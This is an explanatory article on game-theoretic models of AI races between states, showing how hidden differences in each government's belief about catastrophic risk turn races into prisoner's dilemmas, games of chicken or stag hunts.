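# Incomplete information about rivals' catastrophic-risk beliefs in AI racing games

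## The games, and how fear of catastrophe changes them

An AI racing game is a game theory model in which two states each decide whether to develop advanced AI at full speed or hold back for safety. Writers on AI policy usually have the United States and China in mind. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rival, but if both hurry, they may cause a disaster that neither wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers for a state in such a race: it could lose, it could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear, or the AI itself could win and all of humanity lose.

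How a state weighs these dangers depends on its catastrophic-risk belief, the probability it assigns to racing ending in a disaster that also strikes the state. The usual example is a loss of human control over AI systems. Governments can disagree widely about this probability, and none can observe its rival's estimate. Economists call this a game of incomplete information because a player lacks some fact about the game, in this case how the other player values the outcomes. This uncertainty can affect a state's decision as much as its fear of disaster does. A cautious state may race because it suspects that its rival is not cautious, or it may back down for the same reason.

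The most common argument for racing leaves out uncertainty about how much the rival fears catastrophe. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the argument: we would like to stop, but if we do not build the technology, they will, and that would be worse. On this view the rival's fears do not matter, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether racing is always the better choice depends on the payoffs.

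### Three games with the same two actions

Each state can race or pause, so there are four possible outcomes. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) write the payoffs of such a game with three numbers. They call the actions "hawk" and "dove", which might stand for arming and not arming, but race and pause fit the same table. The entries are one state's payoffs.

| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
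|---|---|---|
| **State races** | h − c | h |
| **State pauses** | −d | 0 |

If both states pause, each gets 0. A state that races alone gets h, which may be positive or negative. If both race, each gets h − c. A state that pauses while its rival races loses d. A later essay, *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), connects the gain from moving first with greed and the loss from being caught on the defensive with fear. This fear of the rival pushes a state towards racing, while fear of catastrophe pushes it towards pausing. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which fear is larger.

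The prisoner's dilemma is the oldest of the three games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with its payoffs one hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. Applied to AI, a state in a prisoner's dilemma likes racing alone best, then mutual pause, then mutual race, and likes pausing alone least. Racing pays more if the rival pauses, and it also pays more if the rival races. Game theorists say that racing is a dominant strategy. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of actions from which neither side would gain by departing alone: both race. Both would have preferred that both pause. In the notation of Baliga and Sjöström, racing dominates when h is larger than 0 and also larger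 than c − d. (If h is larger than c as well, the state prefers mutual race to mutual pause and there is no dilemma left, only a race.)

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes, with mutual racing now the worst and pausing alone the second worst. This happens when h lies between 0 and c − d. A state with these preferences races if it expects the rival to pause and pauses if it expects the rival to race. Apart from equilibria in which the players randomise, there are two equilibria, and in each one state races and the other pauses. If the two states are identical, their payoffs don't determine which one races.

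In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing. In the AI version, each state prefers mutual pause, then racing alone, then mutual race, then pausing alone. This ranking holds when h lies between c − d and 0. Each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so mutual pause and mutual race are both equilibria. Baliga and Sjöström think Thomas Hobbes had this game in mind, not the prisoner's dilemma, when he described life without government, because he told men to seek peace as far as they had hope of it and to use the advantages of war only when they had none.

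Researchers often assign an AI problem to one of these games by its subject, which is convenient for sorting scenarios, but the right game depends on what the players believe about catastrophe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based test scenarios for AI safety, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Yet a capability race that is a prisoner's dilemma to a government that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may be chicken or a stag hunt to a government that thinks one more likely.

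### What a state must believe to have these payoffs

The two states in a race may have different preferences, so it helps to sort them by type. A committed racer, known in the literature as a "dominant strategy hawk", prefers to race whatever its rival does. A yielding type has chicken preferences, and Baliga and Sjöström call it an "opportunistic type". A matching type has stag-hunt preferences, and they call it a "coordination type". They also allow for a committed pauser, or "dominant strategy dove", which holds back even if its rival races. Yielding and matching types are both concerned states, meaning that they fear catastrophe enough not to be committed racers, but not enough to pause whatever their rival does.

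The table below shows a concerned state facing a committed racer, both when the concerned state is a yielding type and when it is a matching type.

| Version and type | Lone race | Mutual pause | Lone pause | Mutual race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: yielding type | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Chicken: committed racer | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Assurance: matching type | −1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Assurance: committed racer | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |

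The numbers are illustrative, but they all follow from a simple set of beliefs. Suppose a clear lead in AI is worth 1 to a state, an even race that ends without an accident is worth 0, and a catastrophe takes away 10.

In the chicken version, the danger comes from competition. A state racing alone has time to test its systems and is sure of the full payoff of 1, but two states racing each other cut corners. The yielding type believes a mutual race has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which gives the race an expected payoff of −3. The committed racer puts the chance at 5 percent, for an expected payoff of −0.5. Both assign a payoff of −1 to coming second, which is survivable but leaves the rival with better technology and some leverage. The yielding type therefore prefers second place to a mutual race, while the committed racer prefers to race. The threshold between the two types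 is a believed catastrophe risk of 10 percent, at which a mutual race and second place have the same expected payoff.

The assurance version rests on two different beliefs. The first is that a hurried project is dangerous even when no rival is close behind, so racing itself carries the risk. The second is that coming second is far worse, at −4, because the state expects a rival with a lead in AI to use it for domination. A matching type with a catastrophic-risk belief of 20 percent subtracts 2 from the value of any outcome in which it races, so racing alone falls from 1 to −1 and an even race from 0 to −2. It therefore doesn't want to race against a rival that holds back, but it would still rather race than be dominated. The committed racer, at 5 percent, subtracts only 0.5 and still finds the prize worth racing for. The threshold between the two types is again 10 percent. Above a second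 threshold of 40 percent, a state would pause even against a racing rival, because it fears its own project more than it fears the rival's victory.

Specialists disagree on this scale. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the measure, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as a permanent loss of human control. If experts divide near the 10 percent mark, two governments could well fall on opposite sides of it.

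The assurance numbers are simplified in that both types value pausing alone at −4. An accident in the rival's laboratory would also harm the state that paused, and the more fearful state ought to mind this more. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a resulting objection to their own case for restraint, which is that if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists, so joining in adds little risk and may prevent the rival's domination. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they hold that no real rival is certain to. Which game applies depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds a great deal, a frightened state has good reason to give way, as in chicken. If it adds little, fear of catastrophe is a reason to want both sides to stop but a poor reason to stop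 alone, and the game looks more like a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also show that some fear of catastrophe is not enough to change the game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual pause 3, mutual race 2 and pausing alone 0, and they stress that only the order of these values matters. To account for catastrophic risk, they lower mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing still dominates, because pausing against a racing rival yields 0. They then argue that the winner might not gain complete domination, since rivals can steal or copy models or sabotage the leader, and they lower racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing alone now ties with mutual pause, so racing no longer strictly dominates and the game is on the border of a stag hunt. They also note that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory, but they do not include this in the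 payoffs. If they had lowered mutual race below 0 for that reason and left racing alone at 4, the game would have become chicken.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive a stag hunt from the premises of those who favour racing, which are that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that, on these premises, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so states should prefer that nobody races. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

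The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts thresholds on the same idea. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner takes. An uncontrolled superintelligence costs everyone C. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 percent, while a state that pauses and still gets there first causes none. Each state's expected payoff is then

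P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is the state's own safety level and r its rival's, each equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. Take two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory (the model's σ at 0.1). The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then make racing dominant as long as C is below about 1.6, so that a catastrophe is at most 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From there up to about 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, which they call the Trust world. Above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. If the winner takes less, with W at 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

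Chicken does not appear in that sequence because a second racer adds little danger in this model. The chance of a catastrophe is about 12 percent when one of two equal states races alone and 15 percent when both race, so fear of catastrophe rarely leads a state to yield to a rival already racing. The closest case is a world called Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the one behind races to catch up, but it results from unequal capability. Chicken would be more likely to arise in a model where competition itself made both projects much more dangerous.

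### Types, priors and plans

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of catastrophe and leave differing and hidden beliefs to future work. When beliefs are hidden, each state's choice depends on how much it thinks its rival fears a catastrophe. But the rival's choice depends on how fearful it thinks the first state is, so the first state must also estimate that belief, then what the rival thinks its estimate is, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this endless regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

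John Harsanyi solved this by replacing the game with an equivalent one in which chance, which game theorists call "Nature", moves first and assigns each player a type by lottery. A state's type is what it knows about its own payoffs that its rival does not. In AI races, this is mainly its catastrophic-risk belief. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery, just as card players see only their own hands but know what is in the deck. Harsanyi's main example was two firms competing on price, each ignorant of the other's costs and unsure how much the other knew about its own, but he also had military uses in mind. The encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* records that he was among the game theorists who advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968.

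Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the lottery a metaphor, meaning that the analysis works as if the players had learned their types this way. Nobody supposes that governments actually learn their own fears by a random draw. The lottery describes what each state thinks possible about the other. In the two-type examples above, one number, the prior, sets the odds. It is the probability a state gives, before any signal, to its rival being a committed racer. With a prior of 0.2, each state thinks there is a one in five chance that its rival is a committed racer, and each knows that the other makes the same estimate about it.

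The shared prior is a strong assumption. Two governments with separate intelligence services and separate histories of being deceived have no obvious reason to hold matching estimates. Harsanyi extended his theory to cover players whose beliefs don't fit together, but most later models still assume a shared prior. This ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs and ensures that any bad outcome results from the uncertainty itself, not from one side's miscalculation.

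A strategy in such a game is a plan with an action for every type the state might have been. A state that knows it fears a catastrophe still needs a planned action for the case in which it does not, because its rival cannot tell the cases apart and has to weigh what each type would do. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of these plans, one for each player, in which no type gains by changing its action, given its beliefs about the rival. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery added.

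The possible plans are easy to list when there are only two types, but with a whole range of types it helps to look for simple plans. One such plan is a cutoff strategy, in which a state races if its h is above a certain level and pauses if it is below. Baliga and Sjöström find cutoff strategies natural because they reflect the idea that a more hostile state is more likely to be aggressive. In the assurance version, where h equals 1 minus ten times the catastrophic-risk belief, the cutoff can also be stated as a level of that belief. For example, a state that races only when h is above −1 pauses once it thinks the chance of catastrophe is more than 20 percent.

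### How the rival's racing changes the incentive to race

To choose an action, a type compares what racing and pausing would bring. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival racing. Racing brings h for certain and costs a further c with probability q, so it is worth h − cq on average. Pausing is worth −dq. The net gain from racing is the difference:

**h + (d − c) × q**

In a game with hidden types, q combines a player's prior about the rival's type with a judgement about what a concerned rival would do. That rival is making the same calculation about the player.

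How a state responds to a more aggressive rival depends on the sign of d − c. If d is larger than c, a higher q raises the net gain, so a state has more reason to race when it expects its rival to race. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If c is larger than d, a higher q lowers the net gain, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Matching types can exist only in games of complements, and yielding types only in games of substitutes.

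For the yielding type in the table, h is 1, d is 1 and c is 4, so its net gain is 1 − 3q. It races when it thinks the rival less than one-third likely to race, and backs down when it thinks the rival more likely than that. The matching type has an h of −1, a d of 4 and a c of 1, for a net gain of −1 + 3q. It turns at one-third as well, in the opposite direction: above that probability it races. The committed racers have net gains of 1 − 0.5q in the chicken version and 0.5 + 3q in the assurance version, both positive for every possible q. (Baliga and Sjöström let types differ only in h, as the assurance version does. The chicken version puts the difference in c, because a state's belief about catastrophe there bears on what happens when both race. They allow that any of the payoffs could be uncertain in reality.)

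A matching type races if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one-third, so it would race if it had no idea what its rival would do and put the odds at even. This makes mutual race the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that a player with no firm expectation leans towards. Under Baliga and Sjöström's test for a stag hunt, mutual race is risk-dominant if the two states' values of h add up to more than c − d. Here they add up to −2, which is more than −3. So even two matching types that know each other's payoffs and both prefer mutual pause have some reason to doubt that they will get there. The same criterion gives no answer for two identical yielding types, since in chicken it favours the state with the higher h.

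Whether players' actions in an AI race are more plausibly substitutes or complements depends on the technology. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) model a territorial dispute and find that actions are substitutes when the cost of conflict is high, and complements when the cost is low and the first-mover advantage is large. By analogy, a belief that two hurried AI projects would probably end in ruin points to chicken, and a belief that the leader will dominate everyone else points to the stag hunt. Many people who worry about AI hold both beliefs, which is one reason the literature has not agreed on a game.

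Historians have drawn a similar contrast between the world wars. Joseph Nye, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote in their 2009 paper, observed that people often see the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter a planned attack. The policies that might have prevented the two wars are close to opposites. In an AI race, a show of determination would push a yielding rival towards pausing and a matching rival towards racing. A government that misjudges which one it faces could bring on the race it was trying to prevent.

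## What one state does not know about the other

A government can easily misjudge its rival, because states that race for different reasons behave in much the same way. A state's decision depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much it would mind one, what it would do if it won, and how capable it is. These four unknowns call for different responses. For example, evidence that AI is dangerous might sway a government that thinks the risk is small, but not one that already accepts the risk and races because it fears losing.

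### Four reasons to race

In the examples so far, every state stood to lose 10 in a catastrophe, and only the believed probability varied. But catastrophe affects the payoffs only through its probability multiplied by the loss. The committed racer in the chicken version thinks a mutual race has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so it expects to lose 0.5. A state that believes the chance is 25 percent but would lose only 2 by its own valuation also expects to lose 0.5. The two states have the same payoffs and will make the same choices, although one thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely as the other does.

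A government might give less weight to a catastrophe because it seems further off than defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models geopolitical rivalry this way, defining each side's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, because strategic defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control is a prospective one. This payoff does not include catastrophe, so a government with these preferences would race regardless of what it believed about the risk.

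A state's willingness to risk catastrophe also depends on how bad it thinks losing the race would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a race model in which disempowerment by a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. Correcting the assumption could make racing somewhat more tempting, particularly when catastrophe is unlikely, because the risk of losing would matter less.

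A state that plans to dominate its rival after winning has more to gain from racing, and its rival has more to lose from pausing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that alone knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. Two governments could therefore race even if they fear catastrophe equally and both know it, because neither trusts what the other would do after winning.

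A state's capability changes what it can achieve by racing. It may see cutting corners as its only chance when it is far behind, but feel able to be somewhat cautious when it is far ahead.

Writers on security tend to concentrate on capabilities and intentions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps warns that states may be deeply uncertain about both before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work of human thought, and that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. A rival's conduct may depend just as much on its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which is neither a capability nor an intention.

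### Racing while warning of danger

These motives are hardest to tell apart when a state races hard while its leaders speak of danger. AI companies are a close parallel. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, soon voiced support. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan sees the same puzzle in the United States and China, which are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

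Perhaps the leaders do not believe their own warnings, or believe them but think the prize is worth the risk. Either way, the state is a committed racer that would continue even if its rival stopped. But the leaders may also be sincere and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, in which case they would stop if the rival did. Or they may think the rival is close behind, and would slow down if they learned that it was not. While both sides are racing, nobody can see what either would do if the other stopped.

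The first atomic bomb is a historical example. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes how the physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay while the scientists did more calculations. These showed that ignition was improbable, though Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. But the paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, so uncertainty about German capability can't have been the whole explanation.

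A state that warns of AI's dangers may also be eager to win the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that if Washington and Beijing believed in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. On this view, a government that comes to believe AI will be very powerful will both fear it more and want it more.

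Fear of catastrophe might also make no difference to the choice. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a contest in which two players decide when to deploy AGI and the first to do so takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so it lowers the payoff from waiting as much as the payoff from deploying and cancels out when a player compares them. This creates a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

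The assurance example from the previous section shows how the cancellation works. The matching type expects to lose 2 from catastrophe when it races, so a mutual race is worth −2 to it, and pausing alone is worth −4. Suppose the rival's project is just as dangerous to a state that pauses as to one that races. Pausing alone then falls to −6, so racing is better by 4. For the committed racer, the corresponding payoffs are −0.5 and −4.5, so racing is also better by 4. Both types therefore gain the same amount by racing against a racing rival. They differ only when the rival pauses, in which case the committed racer still races and the matching type does not.

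Tan assumes by default that the rival accelerates. This leaves out the case where the rival holds back, which is the only one in which a state's fear would show in its behavior. The result also requires that a second racer add nothing to the danger. When both conditions hold, racing is not evidence that a state is unafraid. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the related conclusion that firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

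### Models in which both states agree

Most models of AI races avoid these difficulties by giving both sides the same beliefs. The clearest example is a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which assumes that two countries have the same information and therefore see the benefits and risks the same way. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy, which corresponds to a pause, and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

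Exactly one of the countries will develop AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost K for the added risk of disaster. (Abraham and colleagues write this cost as c, a letter that already has another meaning in Baliga and Sjöström's table.) The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

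**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K**

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. If K is larger than this gain, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as the stag hunt.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side equals 2. A government that estimates K at 1 is then in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that estimates it at 3 is in a stag hunt.

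| State's action | Rival's action | Payoff if K = 1 | Payoff if K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Pause | 7 | 5 |
| Pause | Race | 3 | 1 |
| Race | Race | 5 | 3 |

If these two governments face each other and each wrongly assumes that the other sees the game as it does, the more fearful one may well pause, because it thinks both would like to pause together. Its rival races, so the fearful government gets 1 by its own reckoning, when it could have had 3 by racing. It would have avoided this mistake if it had known its rival's view, but then both governments would have raced. A model that assumes both governments see the game the same way rules out both the mistake and the disagreement that causes it.

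No plausible values in this model produce a game of Chicken, because K is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This is the same cancellation Tan describes, although Tan presents this model as a contrast because it covers the choice before a race begins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made disaster more likely. In their notation, backing down would become worthwhile if the second country raised K by more than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in the example.

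A longer version of the model adds beliefs about timing. The two countries invest in each round and earn ordinary returns on AI until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these returns matter more, and restraint can last if the cautious strategy yields higher returns in the meantime. A state that holds back may therefore have little fear of AGI and simply expect it to take a long time.

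Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information and differing perceptions as separate extensions for future work. The distinction is useful because two governments may draw different conclusions even when neither has evidence that the other lacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which both choose sabotage. It introduces existential risk only in its last extension, as a possible reason to cooperate.

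Roussel and colleagues let capability vary but treat C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as an objective number. They describe four "worlds": Trust, which is the stag hunt; Subversion, where only the weaker state races; Safe Harmony, where both states pause; and Preemption, where both race.

Their formulas show how easily an observer could mistake weakness for a lack of fear. Suppose both states put C at 2.5, the winner takes everything, and σ is again 0.1. If the states are equally capable, they are in the Trust world. If one state has enough of a lead that it would win 88 percent of the time when both chose the same policy, Subversion occurs at values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, so the weaker state races even though the leader pauses. Its weaker position has made it a committed racer, although it fears catastrophe as much as the leader does.

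If two equally capable states disagreed about C, one putting it at 1 and the other at 3, the first would think it was in Preemption and the second in Trust. Roussel and colleagues do not model such a disagreement, but they conjecture that both the disagreement and each side's access to information about the other's beliefs would affect whether a moratorium is rational. They also argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But people may give that answer because they think a disaster is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. In the model, likelihood and cost are separate, and only the cost varies.

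The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the game depend on P(doom), the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. Let winning safely be worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI −1, and a loss of control −D to both sides. If neither side builds the technology, both get 0. A state that builds it alone expects

(1 − P(doom)) × 1 − P(doom) × D.

This is negative when P(doom) is above 1/(1 + D), and the game is then a stag hunt. Below that threshold, it is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

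If D is 9, a government that puts P(doom) at 5 percent values building alone at 0.5, and one that puts it at 20 percent values building alone at −1. These are the payoffs for racing alone in the assurance version of the previous section. The first government would think it was in a prisoner's dilemma and the second in a stag hunt. But two governments that both put P(doom) at 5 percent could disagree in the same way if one put D at 9 and the other put it at 99.

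The post's dispute with the commentator Hunter Ash is partly of this kind. Ash says mutual restraint could work only if P(doom) were "well north of 50%". The post replies that the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than losing the race. So the two sides could agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about whether a treaty could last.

### When capability is the hidden factor

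Some models of AI races include hidden information, but it usually concerns capability. Emery and colleagues write that most research on uncertainty in conflict has dealt with what each side would lose by fighting, though their own draft, which preceded their 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about capability. A hidden fear of catastrophe is closer to the older subject, since it too concerns a loss that one side cannot observe.

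In Emery and colleagues' model, two competitors draw their capabilities at random from a known range. Each then decides how much performance to give up for safety, and better performance raises its chance of winning. Emery and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known and known to everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found in 2016 that a race could be more dangerous when capabilities were public than when they were private, but in their model the slightest lead in performance guaranteed victory. Emery and colleagues find that this result holds only in races where small leads are nearly decisive.

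Public knowledge leads competitors to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they discover that they are close. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting corners achieves less, and public knowledge is often safer. Emery and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more to the overall risk. Laggards take more chances than leaders, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care.

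These findings don't apply to fear of catastrophe. A state that learns its rival is close in capability may take fewer safety precautions, but a matching type that learns its rival is just as frightened could become confident enough to pause. A yielding type that learns the same thing might press on because it expects the rival to back down.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that capability is hidden and the risk is known. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the chance at each moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If this hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain pacing, which means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the hazard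 is high, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. In one of their numerical examples, these ranges are divided at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1, so a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.4 and a firm that estimated it at 0.9 would disagree about whether pacing could be sustained.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when companies keep new models for internal use. A firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could help by shortening it. This works because the firms already agree about the hazard. If they did not, each could inspect the other's models perfectly and still be unsure whether the other wanted to keep to the agreed pace. Their earlier paper, *Racing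 to Ruin* (2026), instead introduces uncertainty about whether the rival is rational.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no model of an AI race in which each state's catastrophic-risk belief is private. Such a model may exist, but the leading ones either give both states the same belief about the risk or make something else private. Baliga and Sjöström's model from conflict theory comes closer. Its private payoff, h, depends directly on the catastrophic-risk belief in the assurance version of the AI race, so their results apply to a state that does not know how much its rival fears a catastrophe.

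## When the cautious state would rather back down

A yielding state backs down once it thinks its rival is likely enough to race. The threshold depends on what the state gains by racing if the rival pauses and what it loses by racing if the rival races too. In the chicken example, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so the threshold is one-third. In Baliga and Sjöström's notation, the threshold is h/(c − d).

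A state that fears catastrophe more has a lower threshold for backing down. In that example, the threshold is 1 divided by ten times the state's catastrophic-risk belief, so it would fall to one-fifth if the state put the risk at 50 percent instead of 30, and rise to two-thirds if the state put it at 15 percent.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, writes that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once. But a state that is unsure of its rival has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, so the size of the payoffs also matters a great deal.

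### Solving the game with two types

The rival might race because it is a committed racer, which has the prior probability p, or because it is another yielding type that has decided to chance it. If yielding types race with probability r, the total probability of the rival racing is

**q = p + (1 − p) × r**

When p is above one-third, the committed racers alone make racing too dangerous, and every yielding type pauses.

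When p is lower, yielding types cannot all do the same thing. Take a prior of 0.2. If they all paused, the rival would race only 20 percent of the time, and each of them would do better to race. If they all raced, the rival would be certain to race, and each would do better to pause. So if both states follow the same plan, yielding types must race some of the time, just often enough that racing and pausing are equally good. This requires q to be exactly one-third, which gives

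**r = (1/3 − p) / (1 − p)**

At a prior of 0.2, r is one-sixth. The table gives the results for other priors, assuming that the two states' types are independent.

| Prior (p) | Chance that a yielding type races | Chance that a given state races | Chance of a mutual race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

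As the prior rises from 0 to 0.3, committed racers become more common, but the total amount of racing stays the same because yielding types withdraw just often enough to offset them. Once the prior passes one-third, all the yielding types have already withdrawn, so each additional committed racer adds to the total.

The balance is exact only if all yielding types are alike. If they differ in how much they fear a catastrophe, more hostility increases racing, though by less than it would if nobody yielded. The example below, which uses a range of beliefs, shows this.

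The two states might also follow different plans. When the prior is below one-third, there is an equilibrium in which one state's yielding types always race and the other's always pause, and another with the roles reversed. The states could reach either one through some understanding about which of them has priority. Two yielding states would then never both race, but the state with priority would end up in a mutual race with every committed racer it met. At a prior of 0.2, following different plans raises the chance of a mutual race from 11 percent to 20 percent.

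### How two cautious states collide

In the symmetric equilibrium, two yielding states can end up in the race that both most want to avoid. At a prior of 0.2, each races one-sixth of the time, so when two of them meet, both race in one of 36 meetings on average. Neither has made a mistake when this happens, because each took a risk that was worth taking given what it knew.

Collisions of this kind make up 16 percent of all mutual races at that prior. Another 48 percent involve one yielding state and one committed racer, and the remaining 36 percent involve two committed racers. An observer who inferred from a mutual race that neither side was afraid would therefore be wrong about at least one of them 64 percent of the time.

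Baliga and Sjöström give the 1962 border war between China and India as an example of a collision that neither side wanted. Both countries had begun pushing troops into remote, mostly unoccupied mountain regions in 1958 and 1959, partly for domestic reasons. Once committed, neither could back down. A game with a single simultaneous choice captures this well, but it leaves out the chance to back down late. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the Cuban missile crisis, where both sides backed down in time, as a dynamic game of chicken.

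Would the two states collide less often if each could see how much the other feared a catastrophe? A yielding state would then always recognise a committed racer and give way to it. But two yielding states would recognise each other as well, and with no committed racers to worry about, each would race one-third of the time. They would collide once in nine meetings instead of once in 36. At a prior of 0.2 these effects cancel exactly, and the chance of a mutual race is one-ninth either way. When committed racers are rarer than that, hidden types lead to more mutual races, and when they are more common, to fewer. (This assumes that two yielding states that recognise each other still cannot agree on who should give way. If they could, knowing each other's fears would be worth much more.)

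In a game of chicken, uncertainty about the rival's fear causes some collisions with committed racers, but it also prevents some collisions between cautious states by making both states more careful.

### Governments do not roll dice

No government decides whether to race for advanced AI by randomizing, with a one-in-six chance of racing. If the equilibrium required governments to do so, there would be little reason to take its numbers seriously.

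Harsanyi answered this objection in a 1973 article on games with randomly disturbed payoffs. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that the other cannot observe. Each player then has a definite best action and takes it, but the action looks random to the rival. Harsanyi showed that, for almost every game, the pattern of actions approaches the mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players randomise, as these private differences shrink. The argument is known as purification because it replaces mixed strategies with pure ones, which involve no randomising.

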